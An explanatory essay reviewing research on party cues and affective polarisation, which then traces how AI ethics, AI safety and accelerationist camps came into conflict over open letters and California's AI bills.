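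In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether a leader's opposition makes supporters ignore good arguments. Their study included 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some participants read an argument for a position, some learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, opposed it, some received both, and others received neither.

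Tappin and colleagues found that people gave an argument its usual weight even when they knew their party's leader disagreed with it. Suppose 50 per cent of a party's supporters favour a policy. Learning that their leader opposes it lowers support to 40 per cent, and a good argument alone raises it to 54 per cent. Among supporters who received both, support would be about 44 per cent, rather than the 40 per cent expected if loyalty made them ignore the argument. Leaders' positions did change attitudes, often by more than the arguments did, but people treated the two as ["two separate pieces of evidence"], as Rand put it in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*

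Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the results and confirmed them in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*. But the experiment put less pressure on participants than a real campaign would, because they learned only that their leader disagreed, without hearing the leader's reasons or a week of supporting commentary on partisan television. Each argument also had only a small effect, so a campaign without a leader's support would need to reach people many times.

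Party cues may be weaker in everyday life than in most experiments. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used real news reports instead of the short artificial texts that researchers usually write, and found that learning the parties' positions barely changed most people's views. Real reports contain more information about the policy, which gives readers other reasons to agree or disagree. A single report is also limited exposure. The Danish voters changed their minds after days or weeks of heavy coverage, so a long public dispute could have strong effects even if one article has weak ones.

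Voters' willingness to follow their party also depends on why they think it holds a position. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people followed their party less when they learned that it had adopted a policy because of lobbying or campaign donations. Politicians who take money from an industry may therefore find it harder to persuade their supporters to back that industry's positions, if the supporters hear about the money.

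People sometimes take account of the other party's position as well as their own party's, instead of reacting against it. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports this among people who know their own party's view and can answer on a scale. For example, if a voter's party wants no testing of a new technology and the other party wants two years of it, the voter might settle on six months. A yes-or-no question or a final vote on a bill would hide that movement.

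These researchers disagree partly about what a party cue is. A voter who learns that Democrats support a complicated bill learns something about what the bill probably contains, as well as what the party wants. Following the cue can therefore be a sensible shortcut for a busy person who generally trusts the party's judgement. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, accepts that cues raise support within a party and lower it among opponents, but argues that party-cue experiments can't show how stronger partisan feeling affects politics or everyday life. The experiments measure whether people follow a party, but mostly don't show whether they do so out of trust, loyalty or dislike of the other side.

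### Why a president's support can divide Congress

Party leaders affect other politicians as well as voters. In *Dividers, Not Uniters*, a study of Senate votes between 1981 and 2004, Frances Lee (2008) found that a president's endorsement of an idea tended to divide senators by party instead of building support, even on subjects that neither party had made its own.

Lee separated votes on subjects that usually divide liberals from conservatives, such as taxes, from votes on subjects with little ideological content, including science and space. For example, neither conservative nor liberal thought settles whether the government should send astronauts to Mars. According to the journalist Ezra Klein's summary in *The Unpersuaded* (The New Yorker, 2012), Lee examined about 8,600 votes, nearly 4,000 of them on these less ideological subjects. About a third of the less ideological votes split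 along party lines when the president had taken no position, compared with more than half when the president had taken one. Votes on ideological subjects also became more partisan when the president took a position, but they were already likely to divide the parties.

Lee argues that senators share in their president's success or failure. A popular achievement helps the president's whole party at the next election. This gives the party's senators a reason to vote for a space programme they might otherwise consider wasteful, and opposition senators a reason to vote against one they might otherwise like, without any of them having to change their mind about space.

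The difference between the two groups of votes may overstate the president's influence, since presidents choose when to take a position. They may speak up mainly on bills that already face opposition from the other party, or ignore routine bills that everyone supports. But the pattern is hard to explain by ideology, and advocates of a technical policy have reason to hesitate before asking the White House for a public endorsement, which can bring attention and one party's votes at some risk of losing the other's.

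When lawmakers divide over a bill, voters can take cues from how their party voted. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking?* cites an experiment in which Seth Hill and Gregory Huber told people how many members of each party had voted for a bill. People moved their own positions closer to those of their party's lawmakers. A president could therefore divide voters indirectly, by giving senators a reason to split on a subject that few voters had considered.

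### Have voters received party cues on AI?

Most experiments on AI policy have varied the argument without attributing it to a party. In the largest, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The statements were fictitious and had no party label.

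The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement had more effect on people who initially disagreed with it, so opinions moved closer together. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition.

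Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians had avoided AI because raising it would not give them a loyal and angry following. Their results are better evidence about how people respond to arguments than about party conflict, because the experiment removed the information that, in Zaller's account, people use to decide whether a message comes from their own side. A Republican has no partisan reason to resist an anonymous warning about job losses, but might resist it if Bernie Sanders had signed it.

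*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied both the message and the messenger in a survey of 2,142 Americans. People who read about AI's environmental benefits became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. But neither messenger was a party leader, and most readers would not have known how either one voted.

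*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found in surveys that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other voters to want AI systems moderated for safety, bias and other problems. These views match what leaders of those parties were saying, but the evidence that leaders shaped them is indirect, since people who already held them may have been drawn to those parties.

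Changes over time are a little more informative. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats since 2021, but that the two were level in June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Both changes followed Trump's return to office and his public support for the industry, but they also coincided with rapid advances in AI. Anthropic had a partisan gap of only 1 point despite its public clashes with the Trump administration, so the president's anger had not clearly turned Republicans against the company.

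Many Republicans did not know what Trump wanted on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 42 per cent of Republicans thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, 28 per cent thought the reverse, and 30 per cent were unsure. When asked about their own priority, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety. Although 77 per cent approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 per cent had no opinion on it.

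Republicans who had followed the subject were hearing more than one message from their party. By that month, Trump disagreed with many of the party's candidates over AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). As long as Republican leaders disagree in public, attentive Republicans can find a leader who supports either position.

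## Why do opponents in a policy dispute come to dislike each other?

Voters can adopt their party's position on a policy without disliking people who take the other side. Two neighbours may disagree about a reactor or a vaccine rule and stay friends. Researchers have proposed several reasons why such disagreements turn into hostility, and they dispute how much of the hostility is about policy.

### Group membership alone

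People may simply favour their own group, whatever it is. In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel published experiments on teenage schoolboys in Bristol. In one, the boys looked at abstract paintings, and Tajfel told each boy that he belonged to a group that preferred either Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Tajfel had actually assigned the boys at random. Each boy then divided points worth money between two others, knowing only their groups, and could not give any to himself.

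In one set of choices, a boy could give as much as 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or as little as 7 and 1. Giving 19 and 25 earned his group the most money, while giving 7 and 1 put it furthest ahead. The boys tended to choose something in between, such as 12 and 11, which earned their group less money than it could have had but kept it ahead.

Members of what psychologists call minimal groups share nothing except a label. Törnberg and colleagues explain that even an arbitrary label can become the basis of a strong social identity. But people who favour their own group don't necessarily want to hurt another. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues (1992) asked people to share out unpleasant noise instead of money, the favouritism largely disappeared.

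Political parties seem to provoke stronger reactions. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood asked American adults which of two school leavers should win a scholarship. One had been president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans, and the researchers varied their grades. About 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the candidate from their own party.

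Iyengar and Westwood concluded that partisans had ignored academic merit, but their figures are consistent with grades having counted a little. Democrats had an estimated 14 per cent chance of choosing the Republican when he had the worse grades, 21 per cent when the grades were equal, and 30 per cent when he had the better ones. In a sample of this size, these differences could be due to chance. The president of a party's youth club is also likely to hold that party's views, so participants may have been reacting to the candidates' views as well as their party membership.

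In another experiment, 1,252 people decided how much of $10 to give to a stranger. They gave 67 cents more to a supporter of their own party, and 63 cents less to an opponent, than to someone whose party they didn't know, so favouritism and hostility mattered about equally. In a second version, the stranger received three times the gift and could return some of it. The bonus for a fellow supporter was then only 30 cents, while the penalty for an opponent was still 63 cents, so participants distrusted opponents more than they trusted their own side.

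A stranger's race made a difference of less than 10 cents in a similar experiment. Iyengar and Westwood suggest that social norms discourage people from openly discriminating by race, but no comparable norms stop them from showing contempt for the other party. People also choose their party, so others can blame them for it, and politicians set an example by insulting their opponents. *Tribalism in America*, which used similar games with a national sample in May 2019, found evidence of growing division by ideology as well as party.

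### When identities line up

Supporters of different parties may share a religion, a home town or a trade. The political scientist Lilliana Mason argues in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) that hostility grows when these identities line up with party. A Democrat who goes to church with Republicans has reason to think well of some of them, and losing an election is a defeat only for the party. If the whole congregation votes the same way, its members seldom know opponents as anything but opponents, and losing an election can feel like a defeat for their religion too.

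This could explain Mason's earlier finding that partisans' bias and anger had grown more than their policy differences. Political labels also seem to matter in their own right. In survey research described by Scientific American, even conservatives with very liberal positions on the issues tended to feel cold towards liberals. But the surveys covered only some issues, so they may have missed disagreements that mattered to these people.

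*The Rise of Affective Polarization*, which uses American data from 1952 to 2020, presents the main challenge to Mason. It finds that the match between people's social characteristics and their party has barely become closer. Changes in that match account for no more than 2.5 per cent of the rise in affective polarisation since 1980, while the sorting of attitudes by party can explain 53 to 63 per cent.

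These figures make it unlikely that demographic change caused much of the increase in hostility. They are weaker evidence against Mason's broader argument, because the attitudes in the calculation include people's feelings about social groups and whether they call themselves liberal or conservative, labels Mason would count as identities. Shared religion or race could also help explain who dislikes the other party most, even if it can't explain why dislike has grown.

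### Protecting an identity

People sometimes judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group, a tendency called identity-protective cognition. One voter's opinion of a chemical has almost no effect on whether the government bans it, but the voter can lose friends over an unpopular opinion. People may therefore find reasons to doubt evidence that their friends reject, often without realising why.

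The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this idea on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. More than 80 per cent of the Americans they surveyed in December 2006 had heard little or nothing about it. Most of the few who knew more thought its benefits outweighed its risks, so some researchers expected the public to support it as they learned more.

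*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes a study in which about 1,500 people read only a short definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the benefits with the risks on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant a more favourable view.

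The researchers had also asked about people's values. Individualists dislike restrictions on markets and private choices, while communitarians worry more about the pursuit of self-interest. Hierarchs are comfortable with established authority, and egalitarians object to inequality. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to worry least about a new technology and egalitarian communitarians to worry most.

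| Group | Average score without the two paragraphs | Average score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The balanced information barely changed the overall average, but people with different values ended up further apart. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians had not clearly differed before, but afterwards they differed by 0.24 points.

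These are small movements on a four-point scale. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as statistically significant. Republicans and Democrats moved 0.12 points apart, which was not a statistically clear difference. The experiment is some evidence that people's values can divide them over a technology before politicians take sides, but it doesn't show that a partisan gap will follow. It also didn't measure how participants felt about each other. Hostility might come later, if people who have read the same facts can't understand how anyone honest could reach the opposite conclusion.

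James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argued in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that results like these could also come from people who want to be accurate but trust different sources. Suppose two people both think there is a 50 per cent chance that a chemical is safe, and a government agency then reports that it is. One believes the agency is right 90 per cent of the time, and now puts the chance at 90 per cent. The other thinks the agency's reports are no better than tossing a coin, and stays at 50. They are now 40 points apart, although neither was trying to please a group.

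Kahan's next nanotechnology experiment, published by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, examined how readers respond to advocates who seem to hold particular values. This doesn't settle the question either, because a reader might reject an argument from someone with different values out of loyalty, or because they see shared values as a sign of good judgement.

### Are people who reason well more biased?

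Kahan and colleagues reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that people who were good with numbers were the most politically divided over what a set of data showed.

Participants in Kahan's experiment had to read a table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Anyone who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose less often in cities with gun control, in about 75 per cent of them (223 of 298) compared with 84 per cent of those without it (107 of 128). Numerate participants were better than others at finding the right answer when it suited their politics, but not when it didn't.

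*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on 2,355 Americans with five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. Stagnaro and colleagues also list one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. In one of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

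Kahan had suggested that replications failed because their samples were small or unrepresentative, and a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) website questioned whether one of them was convincing. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative sample about twice the size of the original, after one of the original researchers agreed it was suitable. Their result makes it doubtful that skill with numbers increases political bias.

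The researchers did find a smaller bias that didn't depend on skill. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and the difference was still about 8 points after accounting for their prior beliefs about the topic. Druckman and McGrath's explanation fits this result less well, because participants were asked what the table showed, not whether they trusted it. But even someone who only wants to be accurate may check the arithmetic more carefully when a result seems surprising.

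### Mistaken beliefs about opponents

People often dislike an exaggerated version of the other party. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood reported that Americans thought, on average, that 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the real figure was about 6 per cent. They also thought that 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did.

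People also misjudge what their opponents believe. More in Common, an organisation that studies social division, surveyed about 2,100 Americans after the 2018 elections for *The Perception Gap*. Democrats and Republicans each thought that about 55 per cent of the other side held extreme views, but the survey put the true share at about 30 per cent. People who followed the news most closely tended to be the least accurate. Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues (2020) found that supporters of each party thought the other side disliked and dehumanised them about twice as much as it really did.

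Not all of these errors come from hostility. People tend to overestimate the size of small groups even when the question has nothing to do with political parties, so some of Ahler and Sood's participants may just have been bad at guessing percentages. People may also exaggerate their opponents' views because they already dislike them. Either way, the errors can make a policy dispute worse. Someone who wants companies to test a new technology before selling it has little reason to offer a compromise if they believe that every opponent wants no rules at all.

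### Rewards for attacking opponents

Social media may spread these exaggerated impressions, because posts about opponents attract attention. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. They compared how often people shared each post with how many words in it referred to either side, such as "leftist" or a well-known politician's name.

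On average, each extra word about the other side increased a post's shares by about 67 per cent, so a post that would otherwise have had 100 shares would get about 167 with one such word and 279 with two. Words about the author's own side made no clear difference. The link was stronger for members of Congress than for news organisations. Posts that mentioned opponents also received many more "angry" reactions on Facebook.

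A post can mention opponents without attacking them. For example, a news organisation's announcement that the House had impeached Donald Trump counted as a post about the other side if its audience was liberal. The data, which come mainly from the years before the 2020 election, can't show that the words themselves caused people to share a post. Even so, a politician who notices which posts spread has an incentive to write more about opponents, especially in ways that make supporters angry.

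Moral and emotional language may also help posts spread. William Brady and colleagues found that tweets on contentious subjects got about 20 per cent more retweets for each "moral-emotional" word, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. These words, such as "evil" or "shame", express both a moral judgement and a feeling. Rathje and colleagues found a smaller increase of about 10 per cent. In 2021 Jason Burton and colleagues reported that the pattern did not appear consistently in other collections of tweets, and that it predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd theory based on the letters X, Y and Z. The evidence that moral language makes posts spread is therefore weaker than the evidence about naming opponents.

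*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility towards the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity with their own side became more important immediately after each event. Earlier research had found a similar change after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

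Social media could also strengthen political identities even if no one attacks anyone else. Törnberg and colleagues simulated people who received approval from those who shared their identity and disapproval from those who didn't. When technology made it easier to find similar people, identities grew stronger and groups became more uniform. Making it harder again did not easily reverse the change. The simulation shows how this could happen, but not that it has.

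### Is the hostility about identity or policy?

Most of this evidence fits two explanations. One, represented by Bankert and Zingher (2026), is that dislike of the other party is rooted in group identity. The other is that people may dislike its supporters because they expect them to back harmful policies. Researchers have trouble separating these motives because people who learn that someone is a Republican can also guess what that person thinks about abortion, guns and taxes.

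Orr and Huber, in *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States* (2020), asked Americans to rate imaginary people. Each description included the person's party, a policy position, or both, chosen at random. When a description gave only one, sharing a party raised ratings by about 71 per cent as much as sharing a policy position. When it gave both, the effect of party fell by about 52 per cent and the effect of policy by only 10 per cent.

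When participants knew only whether someone agreed with them on a policy, or only whether that person shared their party, agreement counted for 10 points on a relative scale and a shared party for about 7. When they knew both, agreement counted for about 9 points and a shared party for about 3. They therefore preferred a member of the other party who agreed with them to a member of their own party who did not.

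Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, objected that well-known positions on subjects such as abortion also signal loyalty to a party. They compared these party-branded positions with ones that people did not connect with either party. When participants knew someone's position on a branded policy, also knowing that person's party made almost no difference to how they rated the person. Unbranded positions had a much smaller effect on ratings. But when they randomly linked an unbranded position to a party, it began to affect ratings as a branded one did.

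Dias and Lelkes concluded that partisan identity was the main cause of the hostility, but they accepted that policy also mattered. Policy positions not associated with a party reduced the effect of party on feeling-thermometer ratings by around a third, and policy had a larger total effect on those ratings than party did.

Few people connect a new technology with either party at first, so others can infer little about someone's loyalties from their opinion of it. If party leaders then take opposite sides, Dias and Lelkes's results suggest that the same opinion could start to mark someone as an opponent, and people could come to dislike them for a view that offended nobody a few years earlier.

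Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023), in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, replied that earlier results were also consistent with people caring only about policy, because it is hard to change what participants believe about someone's party without also changing what they assume about that person's views. When loyalty and policy agreement conflicted, participants cared much more about agreement. Anderson, in *Policy, Not Partisanship, Drives Affective Polarization*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 50 policies on 2,822 people, so the result is less likely to depend on a few famous issues.

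Evidence also comes from outside the United States. *Policy Disputes Raise Cross-Party Distrust; Immigration Drives the Cultural Effect* summarises an experiment by Noam Gidron and colleagues in ten Western countries or regions. Prompting people to think about policy disputes increased their distrust of political opponents, and among cultural issues immigration had the most effect.

The experiments suggest that when people know someone's policy positions, those positions affect how much they dislike that person more than party does. Outside experiments, people often know only which party a stranger supports, and guess the stranger's positions from exaggerated ideas about that party. Party labels may therefore cause more hostility in everyday life than in experiments that reveal a person's positions.

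What could reduce the hostility depends on its cause. If people dislike opponents mainly as members of a rival group, a compromise on one policy will leave most of the dislike in place. A remedy would have to give people loyalties that cross party lines, or stop opinions on the policy from becoming a sign of party membership. If people mainly object to their opponents' policies, friendly meetings will not remove the cause, but a compromise might, as might learning that the other side's views are less extreme than they thought. If people disagree because they trust different experts, they need information from a source both sides trust.

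Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents can help only when those beliefs are wrong. Someone who thinks embryo research kills human beings may understand its supporters well and still be angry with them for as long as the research continues.

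## How did people who work on AI divide into hostile camps?

People who worked on AI were accusing each other of bad faith by early 2023, before leading Democrats and Republicans had taken opposite sides on the subject. The most bitter of these quarrels was between two groups that both wanted AI companies to be more careful. Party loyalty can't explain that quarrel, so it helps show how far a policy dispute can create hostile groups on its own.

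### Four views of AI

AI ethics researchers study harm that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care. They hold the companies that build and use these systems responsible. They want regulators to make companies reveal how the systems work, answer for the damage and treat workers fairly. The field grew out of the social study of technology and research on biased algorithms, and its two main conferences began in 2018.

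AI safety researchers worry mainly that people could lose control of future systems or use them to cause a disaster, such as a pandemic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this fear into technical questions, such as how to supervise a system whose work is too complex for people to check. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, later brought the field money and recruits. Safety researchers want more testing and better methods of control, and some want companies to stop building more powerful systems.

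Accelerationists want faster AI development. They expect AI to make people richer and healthier, and think delay would lead to avoidable deaths. They also think strict rules would protect large companies from new competitors. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began online in 2022, partly as a reaction against effective altruism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*.

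Sceptics think companies and their critics both exaggerate AI's importance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should prepare for ordinary accidents and misuse instead of trying to stop a superintelligence. AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and software since then have made it much harder to doubt what the technology can do, but they don't show how quickly businesses will reorganise around it.

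These views overlap. Many AI ethics researchers are also sceptics, while safety researchers and accelerationists both expect AI to transform the world. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list much common ground between the ethics and safety camps. Both support many of the same regulations and doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously. The camps differ most over whether anyone will soon build an AI that people can't control. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten will think almost every other problem can wait, while someone who puts it near zero will see that worry as a distraction from people who need help now.

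### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. This open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated images so that people can recognise them. But they accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. In a longer passage that Axbom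 (2023) quotes, they also objected to the institute itself. They called it "longtermist", a term for people who give great moral weight to the distant future, and associated it with dreams of space colonies and trillions of digital people.

Some of this anger predated the letter. Gebru had lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. According to Bristow and colleagues, other AI ethics researchers had also suffered professionally for raising concerns, sometimes at companies that later spent heavily on AI safety. In May 2023, 16 women and nonbinary experts complained that journalists relied on wealthy white men to explain the harms of AI, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023).

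Three weeks later, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis (Goudarzi, 2023). AI ethics researchers could now point out that some of the people warning of extinction were building the technology. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American that existing harms were the real threat.

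Safety researchers also complained that critics called them alarmist or pseudo-religious without answering their arguments. Some safety researchers, in turn, dismissed concerns about bias as political "pet issues".

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then gave their opponents a collective name, TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share roots in eugenics and that their ideas drive the race to build an AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether a label for such a loose collection of beliefs explains anything.

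Ideas can have bad origins, and it is reasonable to ask who funds a field of research. But the TESCREAL label also lets readers dismiss a safety researcher by association. A person could reject eugenics, have no opinion on space colonies and still think that companies should test whether their models help people make biological weapons. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of TESCREAL admit they don't know how many AI researchers hold the beliefs the label covers.

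Some people tried to keep the two causes together. In 2023, a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study agreed that present harms and uncertain future dangers both needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

### Do the two research fields really fight?

Open attacks between AI ethics and AI safety researchers are rare in academic papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model judge how each one treated the other field. About 95 per cent ignored it. The model classified 32 papers as attempts to discredit the other field and 59 as attempts to connect the two. AI ethics papers were more likely than AI safety papers to be confrontational.

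Most specialists ignore other fields, so doing so isn't a sign of hostility, but researchers who never work together have little chance to correct their impressions of each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations linked researchers of the same type. Five per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. The fields are less separate than those figures make them look, because about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both.

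A small number of prominent people therefore carried on most of the quarrel in public, through open letters, interviews and social media. They are also the people outsiders hear.

### Two California bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them if the model caused a disaster. This time the main conflict was between safety advocates and people who feared that regulation would slow development.

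Support for California's AI safety bill did not follow party lines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), supporters included Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, and opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, also opposed it. The industry was divided as well. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it. Hollywood actors and several trade unions supported it.

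Each side questioned the other's honesty. The newsletter From the New World, whose author ran a group that opposed the bill, linked its sponsors to effective altruist donors including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accused the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of making several false claims about the bill, and criticised the start-up investor Y Combinator for suggesting that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. On the left, Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed the bill's defeat on industry pressure.

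Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, after a much quieter debate. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it, but some industry groups still opposed it.

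The experts' report probably helped, because it recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and a well-known critic of the first bill had helped to lead the work. But SB 53 also required much less of companies, leaving out the shutdown requirement and the liability provisions that had caused much of the conflict in 2024. Opponents were also starting to put their hopes in a federal law that would override state rules. The debate may therefore have been calmer only because opponents had less to fear from the bill, and the camps may have been as suspicious of each other as before.

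### Which beliefs divide optimists from pessimists?

Research might bring the camps closer if they mainly disagree about facts, but a conflict of values would need a compromise. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers, executives and other public figures, to find the source of the disagreement.

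Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments into steps, and a third compared and combined the results. The results of all three matched at least 75 per cent of the time. The models labelled each step as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a moral judgement. The process produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find where the two differed.

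On extinction, guests disagreed mostly about whether advanced AI could develop abilities or aims that its designers had not foreseen. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI would improve gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would have time to add safeguards, as they had with jet engines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody could adequately control a superintelligent system. On jobs, optimists expected AI to create new work, as earlier technologies had, while pessimists thought AI could do the new work too. Truong and colleagues found no significant disagreement about moral values on either topic.

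The method may partly explain that last result. In an earlier study that Truong and colleagues cite, language models tended to attribute too many disagreements to beliefs about cause and effect. The guests are also an unusual group. About 88 per cent of those who discussed AI risk were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60 per cent.

The comparison also doesn't cover the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, where values may matter more. Bristow and colleagues think that safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to people who already suffer most from discrimination and poverty. A researcher from each group could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how to spend the same budget.

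### Does talk of two sides make the conflict worse?

Bristow and colleagues published the first version of their argument, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, in December 2023 and revised it in September 2024. They warned of an emerging conflict based on identity, and thought journalists and social media were making it worse by presenting two opposing sides.

People disagree about AI on many separate questions, including how fast it will improve, whether companies should release their models for anyone to modify, and how much power those companies should have. When everyone has to belong to one of two sides, people with mixed opinions become harder to see. Each side then loses what Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators", people who can show their own group that an opponent has a point. For example, an AI ethics researcher who takes the risk of extinction seriously might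 stay silent, and colleagues would go on believing that nobody in their field shares that concern. Hostility grows by the same process when religion, race and party line up.

Bristow and colleagues based this warning on other research and did not test it on people who work on AI. They withheld some of their references to protect individuals and did not name anyone who had commented on the draft, which suggests how tense the subject had become. They also acknowledge that some researchers reject building bridges because they don't think both sides have something valuable to say.

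The groups were still less divided than political parties in one respect, because in 2024 both the left and the right included people who took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismissed it. Broad alliances have since formed. More than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

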